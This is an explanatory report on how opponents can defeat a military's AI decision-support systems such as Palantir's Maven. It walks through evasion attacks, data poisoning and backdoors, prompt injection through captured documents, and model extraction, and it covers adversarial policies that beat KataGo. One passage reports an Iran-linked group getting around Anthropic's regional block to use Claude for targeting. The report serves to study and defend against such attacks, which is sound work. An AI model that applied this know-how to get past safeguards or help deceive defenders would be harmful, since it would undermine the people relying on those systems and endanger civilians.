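# Adversarial AI in Military Decision Support: How Opponents Can Defeat a Force's Own Models

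## How military decision-support systems work and where an opponent can interfere

An AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) is software that uses AI to turn large volumes of data into assessments or recommendations for a military decision-maker. Armed forces use such systems to find targets, judge threats and choose between possible actions. An opponent has reason to make the software produce wrong results, and can try to do so by changing what the system's sensors pick up, corrupting its training data, or planting misleading text for it to process. By convention, Blue is the force that relies on the system and Red is the opponent who tries to defeat it.

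*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision-support software to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees that developers built by hand. Machine learning has since replaced much of that handwork with training on data. This makes the software harder to secure, because an engineer can read and check a hand-written rule, but a learned rule is a very large set of numbers whose quality depends on the training examples.

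### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a programme for labelling drone imagery, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Project Maven is a wider programme that also produces target-recognition models, while the Smart System is the platform on which people see and use the results, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried the platform in August 2020. That test went rather badly, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), but by 2022 the corps had made Maven central to its targeting,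 and by early 2026 every US combatant command held licences.

The 2026 war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, sped up the adoption of Maven. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January and over 100,000 in September. At the same event, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The strike figures do not show how many of those targets analysts had identified correctly.

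In a much-repeated claim about Maven, Probasco (2024) wrote in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the 18th Airborne Corps, with roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of the American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Her team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one development exercise, so the comparison comes from people close to the programme. It also compares exercises that end with live fire at practice targets to a war against an enemy who was trying to survive. The claim may well be right about the labour saved, but it is no evidence of how the 20 would fare against someone working to deceive them.

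### One report, from sensor to strike

Suppose Red parks a missile launcher among trees beside a road, and a Blue drone films the road. The video enters Maven as one of many feeds. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and people in industry told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since.

An object detector, a model that locates and classifies objects in an image, scans the video. When it finds something that resembles a launcher, a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen, and the analyst can confirm or reject the label.

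The next step is sensor fusion, which combines the outputs of several kinds of sensor into one judgement. The platform places the detection on a map with other relevant information, such as an intercepted radio call or an image of the same trees from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image by combining echoes collected along the sensor's path. The fused picture then feeds an assessment. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that a system built on the newest models could produce a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby.

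The user picks the launcher from the list and asks how to hit it. Maven proposes and ranks the available aircraft or guns, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A person then approves the strike. According to Newsmax, Palantir says humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. After approval, the platform sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery's control system, so nobody has to retype them.

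Stanley has described the older arrangement as eight or nine separate systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand. That was slow, and retyping introduces errors, but more people probably looked at each detection before anyone fired. The pace Army leaders hope for leaves little time for a second look. Probasco gives their goal as 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that load evenly and worked in parallel, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

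Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the approval step is less reassuring than people think, because the software has already shaped the choice by the time a human reaches it. For example, an analyst can reject a yellow box drawn around a farm lorry, but if the detector misses the launcher, there is no box to review. The approving officer then never hears of the launcher unless another source reveals it or an analyst notices it.

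### How the detector learns, and what its errors cost

The box depends on a classifier, a model that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of several categories. Engineers usually build one by supervised learning. People label a large set of images ("launcher", "lorry", "empty road"). A training algorithm runs the images through the model, compares its guesses with the labels, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the guesses come closer. It repeats this until the guesses stop improving. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that make this average as small as possible:

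(1/n) · Σ L( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

Here x_i is the i-th of n images, y_i is the label a person gave it, f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction, and L is the loss function, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. Labelling takes a lot of work. According to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, the programme's first training sets contained 150,000 hand-labelled images by December 2017.

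The formula contains no description of a launcher. Training will use any pattern that lowers the penalty, so if most of the launchers in the pictures stood on sand, the model may come to treat sand as evidence of a launcher. Training produces a decision boundary, a surface that separates "launcher" from everything else in the space of all possible images. The boundary may not be where a human would draw it, and many of the attacks Red can make on a trained model move an object's image across it without changing what the object is.

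A detector can raise an alarm where there is no launcher (a false positive) or miss a launcher that is there (a false negative). The model produces a score, and a box appears when the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen, so Blue can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers. With a low threshold, the detector catches 90 launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which makes 198 false alarms. Fewer than a third of its 288 boxes contain a launcher. A higher threshold might flag only 0.5% of the other vehicles, reducing the false alarms to about 50, but catch only 70 launchers, so Blue would miss 20 more than before.

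Whether a false negative or a false positive is worse depends on the situation. A false negative leaves the launcher free to fire. A false positive may waste a missile and reveal the position of the battery that fired it, or it may kill people who had no part in the fighting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 as mistakes that large staffs and careful procedures failed to prevent, and as part of why armed forces want help from AI. An opponent can benefit from either error, using decoys to produce false positives and concealment to produce false negatives.

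### Where Red can act

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides the current American reference vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. It sorts attacks on predictive models, such as classifiers, by whether they happen during training or after deployment, and by which of three goals the attacker has. An integrity violation makes the model produce a wrong output that the attacker wants. An availability breakdown denies users timely and reliable service. A privacy compromise leaks information about the model or its training data. Most of the report's categories apply somewhere on the launcher's path.

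Red can interfere with the scene itself by covering the launcher with a printed pattern or setting up a dummy a kilometre away. NIST calls this an evasion attack. The attacker alters an input to a trained model to create an adversarial example, which stays close to the original by some measure but gets the prediction the attacker wants. Researchers have done this in the physical world with stickers on road signs and with printed spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. In the textbook version, the change is too small for a person to notice, but real attackers use cruder changes. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study that found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred images, without any optimisation. Red might also carry the launcher inside a milk lorry. This stretches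 the definition of an evasion attack, but it exploits the same weakness through distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use.

**The sensor.** Red can leave the launcher unchanged and tamper with the sensor's measurements instead, for example by transmitting radar echoes of vehicles that do not exist. This is also evasion if Red shapes the echoes to make the model give a particular answer.

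In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes before the model is finished. NIST distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the parameters directly, for instance through a supplier. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Planting a backdoor through data poisoning requires more of Red than other attacks do, because Red has to act twice. It must get doctored pictures of launchers with a certain painted mark into the training set, and later paint that mark on the real launcher. The difficulty of the first step depends partly on the number of suppliers. By Probasco's count, at least 21 private companies helped build Maven with the 18th Airborne Corps, and her interviewees thought it might have been as many as 70.

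Maven also contains language models from commercial suppliers, and one of its tools lets users run analyses on documents they upload. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an opponent places text in material a language model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. Red could leave such text in a file that it expects Blue to capture.

**Model extraction** is an attack that aims to get information about the model itself, such as its architecture or parameters. An opponent gains nothing from this directly, but uses the information to prepare a better evasion attack.

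An opponent can target a system's operators by causing so many plausible false alarms that analysts stop checking them properly. It can also behave predictably for weeks until analysts trust the software, then change its behavior. The NIST taxonomy has no heading for these tactics because it classifies attacks on models, but planners still need to account for them.

### How much Red has to know

NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and the model's design. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send inputs to the model and observe its outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks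 mainly to test how well a system withstands the worst possible opponent.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that ordinary customers use, and recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. That judgement fits a commercial cloud service better than Maven, which runs on classified networks. Red cannot normally submit a thousand pictures of launchers and see the scores. It would have to steal a copy of the model, infer its behaviour from what Blue strikes and ignores, or train a proxy model, a stand-in used to design attacks on a model the attacker cannot see. The last method depends on transfer, which occurs when an attack designed on one model also works on another. Transfer happens often enough in published experiments to worry defenders, but it is much less certain than a direct attack, so a laboratory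 success rate means little unless the reader knows what access the attacker had.

### Jamming, hacking and accidents

Jamming floods a sensor or radio link with noise. Blue loses data but usually knows it, because the screen goes blank or fills with clutter. After a successful evasion attack, however, the picture looks normal and the software reports that an occupied road is empty.

Ordinary hacking targets computers through stolen passwords, unpatched servers or a bribed administrator. NIST leaves attacks on the platforms that host AI to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Hacking can also enable an attack on the model, since an intruder who reaches the server with the training images can poison them. But the printed pattern on the launcher requires no intrusion, and even a perfectly secured network would transmit the resulting error.

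Accidental error is the hardest to tell apart from attack, because the console shows the same thing in both cases. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps told Probasco's team that an algorithm's performance had dropped when the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it. Vassilev and colleagues exclude such flaws from their taxonomy because nobody caused them on purpose. Accidents and attacks differ in where the errors fall. Bad weather degrades the detector's view of lorries and launchers alike, regardless of their importance, so a test on enough representative images will give a fair estimate of the damage. Red, however, can choose which objects the detector gets wrong. A detector that is right on 95% of test images can still miss every launcher that Red has disguised, and Blue could not tell this from the test score.

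## Why an opponent's algorithms and data will differ, and what that breaks

A Blue model can fail against Red even if Red has never heard of it and is not trying to deceive anyone. Blue's engineers train the model on what Blue has recorded, rehearsed and assumed, while Red fights with other equipment, other software and other purposes. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's test score is a good guide only to data that resemble the data in the test.
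2. Blue trains and tests its models on its own sensor archives, its own exercises and its own ideas about how an enemy behaves.
3. Red has different data, software, aims and rules, and these shape what Red does.
4. Red's conduct in a war will therefore fall partly outside what Blue's models learned, and the models will do worse than their scores suggest.

The argument here requires only that Blue cannot predict how far a model's accuracy will drop. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) supports this, arguing that mechanical equipment typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways, but that an AI system's failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further. It states that deep neural networks, the layered models behind most modern AI, cannot solve tasks outside their training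 data, and on that ground questions whether they can succeed in war. That claim is too strong, since a detector trained on green lorries will often find a brown one.

Blue relies on exercises because it has few recordings of real war against any particular enemy. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) point out in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that exercises may look like war but take place between allies. The soldiers who play the enemy often come from Blue's own army and know its manuals, so a model trained on their behaviour learns how Blue's soldiers imagine Red.

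The 2026 war with Iran illustrates the difference in aims. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former US official Steven Feldstein says that targeting systems serve mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible and do not address whether more strikes bring victory. Nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and effectively blockading the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials also said that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, so the case is not evidence that Maven misidentified targets. It suggests that Blue's software was good at finding targets, but Iran could lose many of them and keep fighting.

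### Prediction, judgement and countermeasures

Parts of this argument have been around for some years. In *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, a survey for Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Davis (2019) observed that the enemy will have AI too, so any advantage is likely to provoke countermeasures. He added that flawed or manipulated data easily mislead AI systems, and that it is hard to inspect their workings to see when this has happened.

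Davis also doubted that machine learning could predict what people will do. He wrote that it cannot reliably forecast sports contests, elections or international conflicts, at least not within the margins of error that decisions about war require. A system that is right 90% of the time could still mislead a commander badly. He gave no experimental evidence for this general assessment, and forecasting software has improved since. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, accepts that AI will improve short-term political forecasting. He still expects strategic surprises, partly because the data needed to avoid them are often missing, corrupted or faked by an adversary's AI.

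In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) explain why some military tasks suffer more than others by separating prediction (filling in missing information from available data) from judgement (deciding what outcomes are worth). Machine learning makes prediction easier, but it needs good data and people to supply the judgement. Logistics suits automation because it usually has plentiful data and clear goals, while strategy and command have neither. They associate targeting errors with clear goals but sparse data, because the machine then pursues a definite objective using poor information.

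Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that if AI becomes good at solving a given problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". Red might invent tactics that are hard to detect, pursue aims that Blue did not anticipate, or poison the data. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2022), the longer journal version, stresses that commercial firms often have the good data and clear goals that armed forces lack in wartime. This is a useful warning against inferring military performance from commercial success, but it does not establish how much performance will be lost in any one task.

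### What can shift

Statisticians describe distribution shift by asking which probabilities have changed. Let x be what Blue's sensors report and y the truth behind it, such as "attack" or "exercise". *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, gives three categories:

- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. The war moves from desert to forest, so the pictures look different, but a given picture of a launcher still shows a launcher.
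- **Label shift:** p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Red holds fewer exercises, so a larger share of its troop movements are real, but each kind of movement looks as it always did.
- **Concept shift:** p(y|x) changes. The same evidence now has a different meaning.

The remedy depends on what has changed. If the terrain changes, Blue can collect new pictures. If attacks become more or less frequent, Blue can correct the model with a little arithmetic once it knows the new rate. If the meaning of the evidence changes, Blue needs new examples with correct labels, and it may not learn that a troop movement was preparation for an attack until the attack comes.

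*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) adds a fourth category, adversarial shift, in which an agent chooses inputs to cause errors. Unlike the other three categories, which describe what changed in the data, adversarial shift describes why it changed. A clever opponent could cause any of the other three.

### An indicator that changes its meaning

Suppose Blue has a model that warns of attacks from a Red border district. Whenever Red masses troops there, it is either exercising or preparing to attack, and 5% of past cases were attack preparations. That 5% is the prior, the probability before Blue looks at any further evidence. The model watches whether Red moves field hospitals forward. In Blue's records, Red did so in 80% of attack preparations and 10% of exercises. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an attack (A) once Blue sees the indicator (I):

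P(A|I) = P(I|A)·P(A) / [ P(I|A)·P(A) + P(I|not A)·P(not A) ]

= (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.04 / 0.135 ≈ 30%

The hospitals raise the estimate from 5% to about 30%, which is enough to wake a general. Now Red changes its habits. It moves hospitals forward in only 20% of attack preparations but in 40% of exercises:

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.39 ≈ 2.6%

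The indicator now makes an attack less likely than the prior did. Blue's model, which still uses the old rates, goes on reporting 30%.

| | Old rates, which the model uses | Red's new rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals move before an attack | 80% | 20% |
| Hospitals move in an exercise | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of attack if they move | 30% | 2.6% |
| Chance of attack if they stay | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Alarms per 1,000 cases | 135, of which 40 are real | 390, of which 10 are real |
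| Attacks without an alarm, out of 50 | 10 | 40 |

The false alarms are a nuisance, but the error is worse when the hospitals do not move. The model then estimates a 1.2% chance of attack when the true chance is 6.6%, and four in five attacks now come without an alarm.

This is concept shift, because the share of attacks is still 5% but the same evidence now indicates a different chance of attack. If Red had instead kept its old habits but attacked in one case in five, the hospitals would indicate a 67% chance of attack, and Blue could fix the model by changing only the base rate of attacks from 5% to 20%.

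A careful analyst might notice before any attack that hospitals now move in 39% of cases, up from 13.5%. Red could avoid this by making a smaller change. If it moved hospitals in 10% of attack preparations and 13.7% of exercises, the overall frequency would stay at about 13.5%, but the chance of attack when hospitals move would fall to 3.7%. Blue would see as many alarms as before and would learn how well the alarms predicted attacks only from the attacks themselves, which occur in about one of every twenty cases.

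### When Red knows that Blue is modelling it

Red doesn't need to know about the model to make these changes. A new Red surgeon-general might want the hospitals to get more practice. But if Red knows or guesses that the model exists, it can choose the changes that harm Blue most. Outside war, *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that spammers and fraudsters may deliberately cause concept drift, another name for concept shift, to evade the models used to detect them.

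Deliberate adaptation is harder to deal with than an accidental shift because the opponent can keep adapting. If Blue retrains its warning model on Red's new habits, Red can change them again, whereas a forest does not change in response to a detector retrained for it. In games, researchers have trained adversarial policies, which are ways of acting that exploit the weaknesses of one particular opposing agent.

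Red's trick backfires if Blue discovers the new rates, because hospitals that stay put then become the warning sign. Red's safest course is to move hospitals equally often in exercises and attack preparations. The indicator then leaves the estimate at 5%, even if Blue knows the rates. *AI prediction services and risks of war*, an analysis on the LessWrong forum, similarly argues that an opponent who randomises its actions may quickly offset the advantage of using prediction offensively.

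Deception can also be expensive or deadly for Red. Sending hospitals on exercises costs money, and attacking without them means more of its wounded die. Red is therefore likely to change its radio habits or parking patterns long before it changes anything to do with fuel, ammunition or the wounded. Blue has reason to give more weight to indicators that Red cannot easily fake or do without, even if the easily faked ones were more accurate in the data used to train its model.

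How well Red can aim its changes depends on what it knows. Brian Sadler, a scientist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Breaking Defense, a trade publication, "If I know your data, I can create ways to fake out your system." Red might know the data because, according to the same article, good training data are so hard to get that organisations share many datasets widely.

Red can also make the model's output harder to use without reducing its accuracy. Goldfarb and Lindsay suggest that if Blue gets better at targeting, opponents will present it with more controversial and morally fraught targets. For example, a detector might correctly find a launcher in a hospital car park, but better training data would not help an officer decide whether to fire at it.

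### When two automated systems meet

The last kind of failure can occur without bad data. Two systems may each work as their designers intended and still produce a result that neither side wanted. Paul Scharre described this problem in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 report for the Center for a New American Security. Competitors are unlikely to share their algorithms, so neither side can test how its system will behave when it meets the other's. Making a system predictable doesn't solve the problem, because an opponent who can foresee what the system will do can exploit it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking.

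His main example is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that an automated program started the crash by completing in 20 minutes a sale that would normally take several hours, and that high-speed trading programs then reacted to it. Others have disputed that account. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator held him at least partly responsible for the conditions behind the crash. The crash may therefore have involved both programs that interacted in ways nobody had planned and a person who took advantage of how they behaved.

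Regulators responded to flash crashes with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, more than 1,000 of them tripped. In a war, no regulator can halt the fighting while each side checks its software. Scharre's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) calls the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war."

The same thing could happen more slowly between two decision-support systems. In the earlier example, with the warning model's original rates, the model gives a 30% chance of attack once the hospitals have moved. Blue puts its air defences on alert. Red's own warning software flags the alert, and Red disperses its aircraft to protect them. Blue's model also treats dispersal as an indicator, eight times as common before attacks as in exercises. It combines the two indicators as if they were independent and gives a 77%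 chance of attack. But Red dispersed because of Blue's alert and would have done so whether it was preparing an attack or an exercise, so the correct figure is still 30%. If Blue's records came from years when Red had no such software, they could not have prepared the model for this.

Davis likewise expects systems from opposing sides to interact in unforeseen ways, such as by choosing the wrong targets. For now this is mostly reasoning by analogy. The 2010 crash shows that trading programs can interact in this way, but those programs acted without human approval, whereas a person approves Maven's recommendations.

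Goldfarb and Lindsay question the usual conclusion that AI will speed up war and make accidental escalation more likely. They think AI may make wars longer and less decisive, because opponents will attack Blue's judgement and political will. O'Connor's account of the Iran war fits that expectation, although many wars dragged on before AI existed. Much of the disagreement depends on how much time people have to think. Scharre was writing about weapons that can act faster than a person can intervene, while Goldfarb and Lindsay assume that people still have to work out what a prediction means. Their assumption holds for a decision-support system as long as the approving officer has time to doubt its output. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would reduce that time and bring the system closer to the weapons Scharre described.

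### What if both sides use the same models?

The main objection to this argument is that Red's algorithms and data may not differ much from Blue's. Few organisations can afford to build the best models, and anyone can download some of them or rent others. Davis himself expected many countries to rely on the same experts, companies and supply chains. If Red and Blue staff officers question the same language model, they may get similar plans, and Blue's training data may represent Red quite well.

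There is some evidence for this kind of convergence. In December 2025, the US Department of Defense launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial language models, with Google's Gemini. It added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and of Grok on 31 August 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. By then, more than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform. The total was already close to that in early July, according to Kelley (2026), *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. This total includes everyone who has joined, even people who tried the platform once, so it is a poor measure of how much the department relies on these models.

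US Central Command used Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Business Times' *Claude AI helped bomb Iran. But how, exactly?* (2026). In September Anthropic disclosed that an Iran-linked group had used Claude to locate US naval forces and draft targeting recommendations. The group drew on public material such as satellite images, ship-tracking data and captions of military photographs, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*. Anthropic blocks access to Claude from Iran, but users can get around this with foreign phone numbers and software that disguises their location.

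So people on both sides of one war seem to have used the same commercial model, but that does not mean their armed forces had the same decision-support system. Anthropic did not name the group, and an Iran-linked account need not belong to Iran's armed forces. Nobody has disclosed what Claude's "target identification" for Central Command involved. Hours before the strikes, President Trump had also ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, although removing it was going to take months. The version of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil is for unclassified work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration. The overlap is mostly in general-purpose language models, and there is much less reason to expect it in the detectors that look for launchers.

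Even if both sides used the same model, it would give them different answers because they would supply different documents and ask for different things. Red would still have its own secret intelligence, its own rules about what it may attack and its own idea of winning. Armed forces also share data less readily than software. Deborah Frincke, then research director of the US National Security Agency, told the conference covered by Breaking Defense that her agency draws on outside algorithms but finds data harder to share. The two sides' data may still overlap, because both benefit from having more of it. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes an incentive to mix military intelligence with commercial and open-source information, which an opponent can often buy or read as well.

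One clear benefit of convergence would be that Blue could query the shared model to see what advice Red would get. This would help if Red tended to follow the advice and Blue could guess what Red had asked. Red could do the same to Blue.

Building a classified model from a public one would also make Blue's systems easier to attack, because Red can download the original and study it for as long as it likes. Feldman and colleagues argue that the original's weaknesses would probably survive Blue's changes. Engineers often adapt a model by transfer learning, which means training it further on a smaller, related dataset, and this alters only a small part of the network. The paper bases its argument on how transfer learning works, does not test it on a military system, and predates today's language models. But it identifies a trade-off for Blue, since Red has less to guess about Blue's model the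 more it resembles Red's own.

Models that share a weakness can also all fail at once. Scharre observes that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but identical machines can. Feldman and colleagues recommend building several different models for the same task, but doubt that companies and universities will do so because they value raw performance more than survivability. GenAI.mil now offers models from several suppliers, partly to avoid dependence on one. This helps if the models have different weaknesses, but having several suppliers does not guarantee that they do.

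Finally, the owner of a shared commercial service can see how both sides use it. Anthropic banned the Iran-linked account and passed what it knew to the US government. A group that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no supplier who could notice what it is doing.

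## How an opponent can learn to beat a trained planning agent

Some military software recommends moves, such as a course-of-action generator that drafts plans for a staff to compare, a wargame agent that commands simulated units, or an air-combat agent that flies a simulated fighter. Red can study how such an agent behaves and pick the reply the agent handles worst. Red only makes moves that the contest allows, so it doesn't need to tamper with sensors or code.

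### Learning by playing

Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (2025), a paper on combat simulations, describes the basic loop. The agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to raise the long-run total reward.

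In a contest the reward also depends on what the opponent does, so engineers have to supply an opponent. They can script one, but agents that train against scripts typically cope badly with new tactics, according to *AgilePE* (2026), a paper on drone pursuit. The usual alternative is self-play, in which the agent plays against copies of itself, which improve as it does. Self-play has produced excellent players of Go, poker and StarCraft II. But the agent can overfit to a single opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones, a well-known fault that *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Engineers therefore often keep a pool of past versions and make the agent play most often against those it struggles to beat.

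An agent trained against past versions of itself still faces a narrow range of opponents. In theory, idealised self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. But *SUB-PLAY* (2024) points out that self-play cannot guarantee reaching one in a finite amount of training. An agent can beat every opponent in its training pool and still have a weakness that none of them exploited.

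### Exploitability

Exploitability is the value an agent could guarantee with optimal play, minus what it gets against its worst-case opponent. If π is Blue's policy, σ is Red's and u is Blue's expected payoff, then in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss:

exploitability(π) = max_π′ min_σ u(π′, σ) − min_σ u(π, σ)

The first term is the best result that any Blue policy can guarantee. The second is the result Blue gets with its actual policy when Red plays the best reply.

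Suppose Red can attack by a northern or a southern road, and Blue can defend only one. Blue wins if it defends the road Red attacks. In the records used to train Blue's model, Red attacked north 70% of the time, so the model always defends north and wins 70% of the time against that pattern. If Red notices this, it can attack south every time, and the model never wins. If Blue tosses a coin instead, it wins 50% of the time whatever Red does, and no policy can guarantee more. The exploitability of always defending north is therefore 50 percentage points.

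| How often Blue defends north | Wins against the old Red | Wins against the worst-case Red | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 0% | 50 points |
| 80% | 62% | 20% | 30 points |
| 60% | 54% | 40% | 10 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Tossing a coin lowers Blue's chance of winning from 70% to 50% against a Red that has not changed. If q is the probability that Red has noticed, always defending north wins with probability 0.7 × (1 − q), which falls below 50% once q exceeds about 29%. Blue cannot determine q from the old records.

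A test on those records would also rank the four policies in the wrong order for anyone worried about a clever Red. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that evaluation against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. In small games, researchers can calculate the worst-case opponent exactly. Go has too many possible states for this (about 10^172), so they train an opponent against the agent and count its wins. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better attacker might win more often.

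### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) applied this method to two-player games between simulated robots. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Gleave's team froze each victim's policy and trained a new opponent against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. The attacker could sample the victim's actions without limit but could not see its internal numbers. Training one opponent took about eight hours on four processor cores.

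In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the team blinded the runner to its opponent by fixing the reading of the blocker's position at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, so the attack must have worked through what the runner observed. But blinding also made the runner do worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose to 78%.

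Strange behaviour alone was not enough. Blockers that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of the time, although such opponents won 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. In sumo, where a robot that falls over loses, the adversaries did worse than normal opponents against two of the three humanoid victims.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But repeating the attack on the retrained runner produced a new adversary that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner. These robots played below human level, though, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

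### A superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its parameters.

Their first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The team then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

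Next they trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It led KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This worked even when KataGo looked ahead. The amount of lookahead is measured in visits, roughly the number of search steps before each move. At 4,096 visits, where the team estimates that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, the adversary won 95.7% of 1,052 games. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

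The adversary played Go poorly and lost to amateurs. A player that can beat the champion may therefore still lose to weaker players.

In games KataGo lost to the ring attack, its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often one move before the capture. An officer relying on a planning tool with the same flaw would see high confidence until it was too late to change the plan.

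Without further training, the adversary also beat two other superhuman programs in a small share of games, 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

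### Attempts to repair the Go programs

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two of their own by training new adversaries against each. In their first defence, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining the victim for nine rounds. In their second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness.

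| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Final adversary of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
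| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Every other attack in the table is a version of the ring attack. Humans see only slight differences between these versions and find them about equally easy to stop, but what the programs learned from one version did not reliably carry over to the next.

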